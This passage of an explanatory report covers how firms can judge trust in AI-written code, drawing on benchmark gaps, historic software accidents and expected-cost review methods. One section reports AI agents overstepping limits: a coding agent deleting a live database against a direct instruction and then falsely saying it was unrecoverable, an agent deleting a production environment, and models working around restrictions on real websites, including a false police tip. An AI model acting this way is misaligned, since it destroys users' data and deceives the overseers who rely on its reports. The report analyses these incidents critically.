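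Ordinary work inside AI companies may show an even wider gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the difference may arise because the benchmark estimates are extrapolations and because nobody could complete some everyday requests as asked, but only an enormous error in the method could account for all of it.

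### Faults that are hard to see

Expert graders can catch faults that tests miss only if those faults are visible to them, and AI output can look more finished than it is. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu et al., 2025) compared an expert-written document from systems engineering, the discipline of making the parts of a large system work together, with matching passages generated by several general-purpose language models. Text-comparison algorithms couldn't tell the two apart when the prompts were good. But a close reading showed that the models had fixed requirements too early, given unsupported numbers and specified too much.

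The models in that study are now old, and nobody had adapted them to the field, but the failure would still be a problem for the firm that makes infusion pumps. Suppose a model drafts a requirement that the air-in-line alarm must repeat every 30 seconds. The requirement is precise and testable, so the task looks closed and carefully done. An engineer could build and verify it without learning that nobody had done the open-ended part of the task, which is to study how nurses respond to an alarm at that rate.

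Security and concurrency (handling several activities at once) cause trouble even in small pieces of code. A test of a photo upload might confirm that ordinary files arrive safely, but an attacker will look for a strange file name that overwrites something on the server. If a timing fault appears once in a million operations, 10,000 test runs have only about a 1% chance of triggering it. But if 10,000 pumps each perform the operation 100 times a day, the fault will appear about once a day.

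Neither of METR's comparisons scored security or concurrency separately. Reviewers may have noticed such faults in some changes, but they read the code without attacking it or running it under heavy load. The 24-point gap therefore measures what maintainers could see, and the share of AI-written changes with a serious hidden fault could be higher or lower than their verdicts suggest.

### From more code to more software

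If AI is much better at writing code than at the work around it, the amount of code should grow faster than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared their later output.

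With all three generations of tools in use, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other.) If, for illustration, the two have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, doubling the AI's contribution raises the stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of AI-written code raises it by only 26%.

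This is limited evidence about AI's abilities. Releases may lag because people can't review all the new code, because they see no reason to release more often, or because AI makes poor decisions about what to build, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and it measures quality only by ratings and downloads. Still, it shows that a large gain on the more closed part of the job has so far brought a much smaller gain in the finished product.

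### Is the gap closing?

The evidence supports two views of the gap between closed and open-ended tasks, each for a different part of the gap. One is that AI will always be weaker at open-ended work. The other is that agents have lacked context and feedback, and that the gap will close as they get both.

Much of the difference between test scores and maintainers' verdicts looks temporary. An agent can fix missing documentation, broken formatting rules and departures from unfamiliar conventions once someone points them out. METR gave its agents no such help, and in the 2025 experiment it used only a basic setup. A team that writes down its conventions and gives the agent feedback should see a smaller gap, though neither study measured how much smaller.

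The agents that produced the failed research papers had days to work, more than enough money and repeated rounds of criticism that raised many of the same faults as the human experts, so missing feedback can't explain the failures. The agents treated the most damaging objections much like the minor ones. They lacked a sense of which problems were fatal and when to start again.

That weakness may also fade more slowly, because developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work which is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. If models learn to grade open-ended work reliably, training could extend to it. The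 AI reviewers in the research experiment are a hopeful sign, but since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

The speed of change is the strongest evidence against a permanent limit. The best average on Epoch's staff tasks rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports, although the two rounds may not be fully comparable. Before the October report, Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

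The gap is probably closing, though more for following unwritten conventions than for judging whether a problem has really been solved. A firm shouldn't assume that AI will stay bad at open-ended work, or that a model with high coding scores is already good at it.

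## Where do the costliest software errors come from?

A firm needs to know both how often an AI gets a task wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. The best evidence on harm comes from accidents that official boards and safety researchers have reconstructed in detail, and the classic cases are older than AI coding tools. Some began with a small mistake in a closed task. In others, the code did more or less what its specification required, but the specification was wrong for the machine the code controlled.

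### A missing unit conversion

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from a lander that would arrive later. Spinning flywheels kept the orbiter steady, but they gradually sped up, so it fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and passed it to the navigators in a file.

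NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a file that recorded thruster firings in the wrong unit. The specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit of force multiplied by time, but the program that wrote the file used pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10. The navigation software read the 10 as newton-seconds and underestimated the push by a factor of 4.45.

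These small errors added up over nine months. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars on its first approach. Calculations with the corrected units put the height at 57 km, below the 80 km that NASA considered the minimum survivable height. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter passed behind Mars, and NASA never regained contact.

The conversion was as closed a task as the pump maker's dose function. The specification named the unit, and anyone with a calculator could have checked the result. The spacecraft's software did the same calculation correctly and sent the resulting changes in speed to Earth, but the navigators didn't know about those figures until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison with tracking data might have exposed the mistake.

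Other checks failed too. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program end to end. For the first four months, formatting faults made the files unusable, so the navigators worked from the contractor's emails. When they switched to the files in April 1999, they noticed within a week that something was wrong. But they could directly measure movement only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to it. They raised the discrepancies by email but never entered them in the project's formal problem-tracking system. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit but had not prepared one.

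A separate engineering decision made the error worse. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar array, and engineers had dropped a daily flip of the spacecraft that would have cancelled the effect. The thrusters therefore fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and nobody had told the navigators why.

In an early statement reproduced in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed its systems engineering and checks for the loss, not the error itself. Improving them is a reasonable remedy, since people will always make such mistakes. But correct code alone would also have saved the spacecraft.

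The board reported quickly because Mars Polar Lander was due to arrive in December. It recommended checking the units throughout that project, but NASA lost the lander too. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* attributes the second loss to software that misinterpreted a sensor signal as a landing and shut the engine down too early. Checking the units, however thoroughly, would not have found that fault.

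### A radiation machine with no hardware backup

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much more intense electron beam at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. Without the target in place, that beam could kill a patient. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, as described in lecture slides by Feitelson, reports that hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Prokop counts four deaths and two lasting injuries.

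*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, describes an error at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. An operator selected X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed the entry to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, one part of the program registered the change and another did not, and the machine could fire the intense beam with no target in the way. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of events. Because only fast typing triggered it, the hospital's physicist had to practise the keystrokes at speed to reproduce it reliably.

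The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program used a one-byte variable to record whether it still needed to check the position of the machine's parts, and zero meant no check was needed. It added one to the variable on every pass through a setup routine. Because a byte can't hold a number above 255, the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the button at that moment, the program skipped the check.

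Both faults were in the code, but a decision about the design of the whole machine made them lethal. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains that the designers relied on the computer alone for safety and included no hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that block a dangerous action whatever the software does.

The investigation of early injuries also failed. The manufacturer modified Yakima's machine in September 1985 after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. That December, a Yakima patient developed striped reddening of the skin after treatment, and the hospital continued to treat her on the same machine. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until later accidents made the cause clear.

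### A rocket outside its specification

Ariane 5, Europe's new heavy rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996. It broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, destroying four research satellites. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) established the sequence of events from flight data, the recovered guidance units and a simulation that reproduced the failure.

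The rocket had two guidance units, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. Each unit calculated a value related to horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. When the value went over that limit, the reserve unit shut down, and the active one did the same a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

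The calculation aligned the guidance units before launch and had no purpose during the flight. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature. The project kept it anyway, presumably because changing software that worked seemed riskier than leaving it alone.

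The unprotected conversion was also deliberate. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this type of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification.

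That omission also explains why testing missed the problem. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its specification, which did not require a test of the new trajectory. Full-flight simulations could have caught the error, but they used software in place of the real guidance units. The project team had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already proven.

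Even the shutdown followed the specification, which required the processor to stop after any error of this kind. Stopping makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the reserve unit will probably still work, but it offers no protection from a design error that both units share. The board objected to the underlying assumption that software is correct until someone shows it to be faulty. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods have shown it to be correct.

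### An aircraft that relied on one sensor

Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down when it flew at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The pilots tried to counteract it but lost control. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that 189 people died on Lion Air flight 610 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

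The safety issues listed in the US aviation regulator's review (FAA, 2022) concern the design. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's angle sensors, could repeat its command after the pilots had countered it, and could move the tail surface a long way. On both flights, the sensor falsely indicated a steep angle, and the software responded much as Boeing had intended.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots as the backup. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Boeing had assumed they would recognise the problem immediately, take action and, if it continued, follow an existing emergency checklist. Boeing tested an unintended activation on test pilots in a simulator, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's assumptions didn't match the type of failure that later occurred. The NTSB was also concerned about how pilots cope with several alarms at once,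 and pointed out that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction.

Assumptions about how people will respond, such as the pump maker's assumption that a nurse will be close enough to hear an alarm, are not part of the code. Testing MCAS against its specification could have confirmed that it moved the tail by the right amount, but not that a crew facing several warnings at once would work out what was happening in time.

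The accident also had causes outside engineering. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management, and very weak oversight by the FAA. JURIST's summary of the same investigation also lists pressure to keep up production.

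### Was the code wrong, or the specification?

The four accidents differ in whether the code met its specification and whether the specification suited the system. Prokop groups them differently in a study of 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023.

| Accident | Did the code meet its specification? | Did the specification suit the system? | Prokop's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | No | Yes | Wrong data |
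| Therac-25 | No | No, it left safety to the software | Programming error |
| Ariane 5 | Largely | No | Programming error |
| 737 MAX | Largely | No | Missing code, not reasonably foreseeable |

The classification of the Ariane 5 failure depends on how far back the analyst traces its cause. The unprotected conversion was a programming error in the narrow sense. But a programmer working only from the guidance unit's specification could not have known that the value would be too large, and the inquiry board blamed errors in both specification and design. Prokop's study does not examine why people wrote the software as they did.

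Prokop's classification of the 737 MAX as an "unknown-unknown" is harder to defend. Prokop reserves that label for problems that a project could not have discovered with reasonable effort, and admits that the judgement is highly subjective. But sensors fail regularly, and reviewers could have asked what MCAS would do if its only source of data was wrong.

Prokop found that 40% of all the incidents involved missing code, meaning that the software had no instructions for a situation its developers had not anticipated or specified. Ten incidents, or 18%, were ordinary programming errors (the study's abstract gives 16%). This fits the view of Leveson and Turner, who considered the Therac-25 case unusual because coding errors played a part. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave something out or mishandle conditions in the surroundings.

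The pattern is weaker among the fatal incidents. Seven of Prokop's 55 incidents killed people, and three of those were programming errors, compared with seven of the other 48. One involved the Therac-25. Another involved a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a missile in 1991 because a rounding error had grown over time, and 28 soldiers died. The third involved the BD Alaris infusion pump, whose software Prokop links to 55 injuries and one death. Seven cases are far too few for a reliable comparison, and the 737 MAX alone accounts for most of the deaths, but the record does not support the conclusion that dangerous errors come only from open-ended work.

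### What testing found in two spacecraft

Accident reports cover only the errors that nobody caught in time. In her 1993 paper *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, software researcher Robyn Lutz studied errors that engineers caught before launch, when they tested the assembled software of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to Adrian Colyer's 2017 summary of the paper, 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

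For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness in the development process had made that mistake likely. The most common fault was a function that was present but behaved incorrectly, which accounted for 52% of the safety-related errors in Voyager and 47% in Galileo. In other cases, the program left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or used the wrong value for a condition or limit. Errors in conditions and limits were especially dangerous, with 73% of them related to safety.

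Developers' failure to recognise or understand a requirement was the main cause of the many faults that look like ordinary bad code when counted this way. In nearly half of those cases, the requirement was missing altogether. The remaining faults were in interfaces, where the software exchanged data with other parts of the spacecraft. They came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from misunderstandings within a team. Less dangerous errors more often came from the later design phase.

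These results cover only errors that remained when the engineers tested the complete system. Programmers had presumably already found many simple slips in their own modules, so the study can't show what share of all dangerous errors begin with requirements. An AI agent that tests its own functions thoroughly may leave a similar mix, with few obvious bugs and a larger share of errors about what the system needed.

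Lutz's recommendations therefore include looking for hazards while the requirements are still being drafted, telling every team about changes that seem to affect only one, and specifying how the software should react to bad input. Lutz also wanted projects to divide responsibility for the software by module, but not communication.

### Leveson's case for looking at the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied software accidents for decades, argues more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system and can't be established for software alone. A program can hurt someone only through a machine, a person or a decision. A reliable program, meaning one that always does what its specification says, may still be dangerous because the specification is wrong. An unreliable one may do no harm if something else blocks its mistakes. On this view, showing that every part is correct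 doesn't show that the whole is safe. Leveson and Turner concluded that most accidents come from complex interactions between components and activities.

The strongest evidence comes from cases where two systems ran almost the same software, and the same code had different consequences in each. The Therac-20, an earlier radiation machine, had the same timing fault as the Therac-25, but it also had independent hardware interlocks, so the fault blew fuses and nobody linked it to an injury. Ariane 4 flew safely with the guidance software that destroyed Ariane 5.

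The evidence for organisational causes is less convincing. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find poor communication or an overworked team, as the Mars board did, but many successful projects presumably have the same problems. Without comparing failed and successful projects, nobody can say how much improving communication would reduce the risk. The investigations are also uneven, and Leveson's study of spacecraft accidents found several official reports that blamed software without examining how it was developed.

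Correct code remains just as important. Leveson and Turner regard good basic software engineering as a minimum, and the Mars orbiter would probably have survived its other problems if the ground program had used the right unit. But the system view explains why the same bug can be a nuisance in one product and lethal in another. It also suggests that independent safeguards deserve as much attention as the code, and these may be getting rarer. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson warned that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

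### When an agent can touch live systems

The older accidents happened when people put faulty software or a bad design into use. An AI agent can also do damage while it is still working, by running a command on a real system. Three incidents show why it is worth separating faults in the agent's code, its permissions and its conduct.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service creates software from written descriptions. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. By his account, it still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, which was false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to separate development databases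 from live ones automatically.

The agent's conduct was clearly at fault, not its code. The deletion command worked normally, but the agent broke a direct instruction by running it and then gave a false account of the damage. Replit had also let an agent developing an application delete the data of the application's real users. With a separate development database, the same misconduct would have destroyed only test data. Lemkin published the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of why it acted.

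Responsibility is more disputed for an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS service had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said that an engineer had broader access than intended, that Kiro requests approval by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected one service in one region.

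Amazon responded partly by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. Its explanation that permissions were too broad plausibly accounts for how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not for why it did so. If the newspaper's account is right, the agent took a drastic step that a careful engineer would have questioned. The incident is evidence that an agent with an engineer's permissions needs at least the same controls as the engineer. It doesn't show that agents are worse than people, since, as Amazon argued, a person with the same access might have made the same mistake.

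In October 2026, Anthropic described cases in which the main problem was its models' conduct, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model ran into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

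One of these actions was just a web form submission. Fortune reported that month, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Filling in a form takes almost no skill, and doing it on a test copy of the site would have been harmless, but this form was connected to real investigators. The site marked the tip as spam. The police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the submission. The harm was limited partly because of a filter that Anthropic didn't control, so this case is weak evidence that the next such action would be harmless.

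All three incidents were far less serious than the older accidents, and a few publicized cases aren't enough to estimate how often agents behave this way. But reviewing an agent's code the next morning can't undo what the agent did to a live database overnight, so how much autonomy it should have depends heavily on how its permissions are designed.

### Where the output ends up

In these cases too, the size of the task was a poor guide to the harm an error could do. To estimate that harm, a firm has to find out what will use the output, what could stop a wrong result from causing damage, and which systems the agent can reach while it works.

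Identifying important software takes some effort because it can look unimportant. The program behind the Mars error ran on the ground and wrote numbers to a file. Navigators relied on it to steer, but NASA's board found that staff had not been trained well enough to recognise it as critical to the mission. At the pump maker, an engineer's spreadsheet for choosing dose limits might look like office software, but a wrong formula in it could affect every pump.

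The impact of an error can also change long after someone has written and checked the code. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought that stating the guidance unit's limits plainly would have revealed the conflict with the new rocket's trajectory. It recommended making every restriction on equipment explicit and reviewing the assumptions about input values that the software depends on.

The pump maker could run into the same problem with its throwaway dashboard. Suppose an agent writes a small function to convert doses for the display, and nobody checks it because the dashboard shows only simulated patients. A year later, an engineer sees that the function has never caused any trouble and copies it into a new pump. The code is the same, but an error that used to put a wrong number on a manager's laptop can now give a patient an overdose. The firm needs to check the function before the new pump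 uses it, even if it is short and has run for a long time without known problems.

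## How can the cost of an error be turned into a level of trust?

The simplest way to connect harm with trust comes from research on office software. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz worked out when a program should act for its user without being asked. He had built a program called LookOut that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, which saved the user some work if the guess was right but put an unwanted window on the screen if it was wrong.

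The program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each outcome a value and weighted it by its probability to get the expected values of acting and of doing nothing. These are equal at a certain probability that the user wants the action, and the program should act only above that threshold.

The same reasoning works for accepting code from an AI, if "the code is correct" replaces "the user wants a meeting". Suppose that accepting a correct result gains B, accepting a wrong one loses L, and rejecting the work gains nothing. If p is the chance of an error, accepting the result unchecked gains (1 − p) × B − p × L on average. That is more than zero only when

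1 − p > L / (L + B)

If a correct result is worth $100 and a wrong one costs $20, a tool's work is worth accepting when its chance of being correct is above 20/120, or about 17%, so even a tool that is usually wrong can be worth using. If a wrong result costs $99,900, the threshold rises to 99.9%. A model at the limit of its METR time horizon succeeds half the time, which is well above the first threshold and far below the second. Horvitz observed that the threshold for the same program can change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else.

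Because LookOut could also ask the user, Horvitz arrived at two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. Suppose asking an expert about a piece of code costs $5 and always settles whether the code is right. For the job with a $20 loss, asking is better than giving up if the code has more than a 5% chance of being right, and accepting it unchecked is better than asking only if that chance exceeds 75%. The 17% threshold therefore applies only if nobody can check the code. With a $99,900 loss, the upper threshold rises to 99.995%.

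LookOut let users set the thresholds, and Horvitz pointed out that anyone who sets one implicitly assumes certain gains and losses. If a team accepts any change it is at least 90% sure of, with no option to check, it is acting as if an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good. That ratio would probably surprise many teams for at least some of their software.

### When a check pays for itself

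Real checks miss some errors. If a check costs c and catches a share d of errors, it prevents an average loss of d × p × L, so it pays when

d × p × L > c

This assumes that errors are cheap to fix once someone has caught them and that the check raises few false alarms.

The pump maker's log script is a useful example again, with invented but plausible figures. An agent has a 5% chance of getting the script wrong, and a mistake would waste $20 of an engineer's time. Reading the code would take ten minutes, cost $10 and catch 80% of errors. That isn't worth doing, because it would prevent an average loss of only 80 cents. A fifteen-second glance at the sorted file costs about 25 cents, and if it catches half the errors, it prevents an average loss of 50 cents. The engineer should therefore check the output without reading the code.

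Suppose an agent changes a production configuration, the settings of a system that customers are using. The change has a 1% chance of containing an error, which would cause an outage costing $50,000. A review by a second engineer costs $100 and catches 70% of errors, so it prevents an average loss of $350 and is worth doing. A 0.3% chance of an error remains. If a third engineer would catch half of the remaining errors for another $100, that review would prevent an average loss of only $75, so the firm should stop after the first review.

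These decisions don't require a precise error rate. The first review of the configuration change is worthwhile if p is above roughly 0.3%, and reading the log script is worthwhile only if p is above 62.5%. A team would make the same choice whether its agent gets 1% or 3% of such changes wrong. When p is close to the break-even point, the team needs better evidence from tests or past work.

A check can save more than it costs even when the work still isn't worth accepting. In the job where an error loses $99,900, accepting the result unchecked at a 1% error rate loses $900 on average. A $20 check that catches 90% of errors cuts that average loss to about $21. If the same check catches 95%, the job gains $29 on average. The team needs to compare the whole job, including the errors that remain, with not using the AI.

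Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes decisions of this kind on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores every code change by its chance of causing an incident in live systems. In the paper's example of the model's accuracy, flagging 10% of changes can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so the same review would prevent 13.5 times as much harm if all incidents were equally bad.

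A system called RADAR lets changes with low risk scores skip human review if they also pass automated tests and an AI reviewer. AI-written changes from sources with a good safety record qualify if they are in the safest half, and other automated changes qualify only if they are in the safest fifth. RADAR had put more than 331,000 changes into use, and the changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. That difference is weak evidence of how much human review would have added, because RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe.

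The score also predicts whether an incident will happen, not how bad it will be. Meta partly covers this gap by barring some automated jobs whatever their score, including ones that target sensitive areas. The volume of changes matters too. RADAR handles more than 25,000 a day, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of an incident per change would mean two or three incidents a day.

### Probability, impact and detectability

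Few programmers write down values for p, d and L before accepting a change, but they can estimate the risk in their heads. In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler, who leads work on AI-assisted software delivery at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes programming with AI as constant risk assessment based on three factors. Impact includes whether a failure would get her called in the middle of the night. Probability depends on how complex the problem is and whether the AI has the right context. Detectability is how likely she is to catch a problem, given the review and other safeguards in place.

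Böckeler had been asking similar questions since the days of autocomplete. In *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants* (2023), she recalled an assistant suggesting a web page element she had never heard of. She could check it in moments by opening a test page in a browser, whereas unfamiliar code for setting up servers would usually take much longer to verify. For a security setting, she looked up a trusted source because she couldn't risk a mistake.

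The same factors also limit how long an agent should work alone. In a talk in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*, Böckeler said she used them to choose a workflow, how much to review and how long to leave the AI unsupervised. She wouldn't leave an agent alone for half an hour if she didn't yet know quite what she needed. According to DevClass' *AI for software developers is in a 'dangerous state'* (2026), she told another conference that the longer an agent goes unsupervised, the more she has to review afterwards.

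The three factors correspond to the terms of the checking formula. After a check, the average loss that remains is

p × (1 − d) × L

Böckeler called them typical components of risk assessment in all kinds of areas, and engineers have long used a similar method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists each way a part could fail, then rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe its effect would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings and deals with the failures that have the highest products first.

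According to InfoQ's *QCon London AI Coding State of the Game* (2026), Böckeler considers only the probability of an error new, because experienced developers should already be able to judge its impact and detectability. That seems right for impact but less certain for detectability, because a reviewer who has learned to look more closely at clumsy code may get no such warning from a model's polished output.

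Detectability also depends heavily on how closed the task is. Böckeler said the assessment starts with knowing what right and wrong mean. A pharmacist can check the dose converter's answers with a calculator, but even a diligent reviewer may not recognise a bad design for the pump's alarms, so d is low for the alarms however much the firm spends on review.

In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), Böckeler sorted AI mistakes by their "impact radius". Mistakes with the narrowest radius only slow the programmer down, for instance when the code doesn't work at all. Wider ones disrupt the team's current work, and the widest make the software harder to change for years. The wider the radius, the longer a team takes to catch the mistake, so impact and detection time aren't independent factors.

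A calculation based on averages can be badly wrong when review misses expensive errors more often than cheap ones. Suppose that 90% of errors cost $100 each and review catches 95% of them, while the other 10% cost $10,000 each and review catches only 30%. On average, review catches 88.5% of errors and an error costs $1,090. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $125 per error after review. The correct figure is $705, nearly all of it from the expensive errors.

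L also depends on whether anyone can undo the error. Horvitz recommended limiting the harm from wrong guesses and having a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. A coding agent can similarly propose a change without applying it, or apply it to one server in a hundred.

Suppose the team in the configuration example adds a switch that restores the old settings within a minute, which cuts the cost of an outage from $50,000 to $2,000. The $100 review now prevents an average loss of only $14, so the team can drop it. But restoring the old settings quickly helps only if someone notices the problem, and it can't retrieve leaked private data or a drug that has entered a patient's vein.

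### A cap instead of a price

The formulas can give an unacceptable answer when an error could injure or kill someone. Suppose the dose converter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous fault, which the pump maker estimates would cost it $10 million in compensation and recalls. An independent check would cost $20,000 and catch 90% of such faults, preventing an average loss of $9,000. Under the formula, the firm should skip the check because it costs more than it saves. The firm would save $20,000 by leaving patients exposed to a risk that brings them no benefit.

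One reply is that the firm should have counted the value of the patients' lives as well as its own costs. Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide, for example, which road junctions to improve, and a realistic figure for many patients could make the check worthwhile. This is a fair defence of using expected cost in a public body that is responsible for both the costs and the deaths. It works less well for a firm's engineering team, because the result depends almost entirely on L, and the people who choose L save money if it is low.

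A cap sets the highest acceptable chance of a dangerous error, and a firm that can't show it has met the cap doesn't release the software, however profitable the release would be. Safety standards set caps like this for graded levels of integrity. A firm can still use expected cost to find the cheapest set of checks that meets the cap, and to go further where an extra check is cheap.

Anyone setting a cap has to say whether it applies to each infusion or to the dose converter as a whole. If 10,000 pumps each deliver ten infusions a week, a limit of one dangerous error per million infusions allows about five a year. The cap could instead limit the chance that the dose converter contains any dangerous fault to one in a million. That is quite different, because a single fault could affect many of the patients who use the pumps.

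Suppose the pump maker adopts the second kind of cap. If an agent writes a dangerous fault into the converter once in a thousand attempts, the checks together may miss only one such fault in a thousand. It would be hard to show that any single review is that good. Three checks that each miss one in ten would be enough, because

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

This works only if the checks miss faults independently of one another. The second check must still catch nine-tenths of the faults the first missed, and the third must catch nine-tenths of the faults both missed.

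Suppose that one dangerous fault in twenty comes from a misunderstanding that all three checks share. Together, the checks then miss slightly more than 5% of dangerous faults, and the chance of releasing one is about one in 20,000, or fifty times the cap. Each check could still catch 90% of faults on its own, so measuring them separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

AI-written programs tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and found that solutions from different models failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Taking a vote among three or five programs gave only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from a single model, the figure was below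 30%.

The problems came from programming contests and had precise specifications, so vague requirements can't explain the overlap. Nogueira and colleagues note that Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in an experiment with programs people had written separately. These results concern programs that vote, not reviews, but an AI reviewer could easily share an AI author's blind spots in the same way.

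*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of planted errors, while one review from each of two different models caught 56.7%. The real advantage may be smaller, because the researchers made this comparison after the fact and highlighted one of the better pairings. Even that pair missed 43.3% of the errors, far more than one in a thousand.

Three obvious checks for the dose converter are to compare it with the pharmacist's hundred answers, compare it with a second converter on random inputs, and have an engineer read the code. All three would probably catch a misplaced factor of 60. But like the formula, they rely on the patient's weight being in kilograms, so none would prevent the overdose caused by a weight in pounds.

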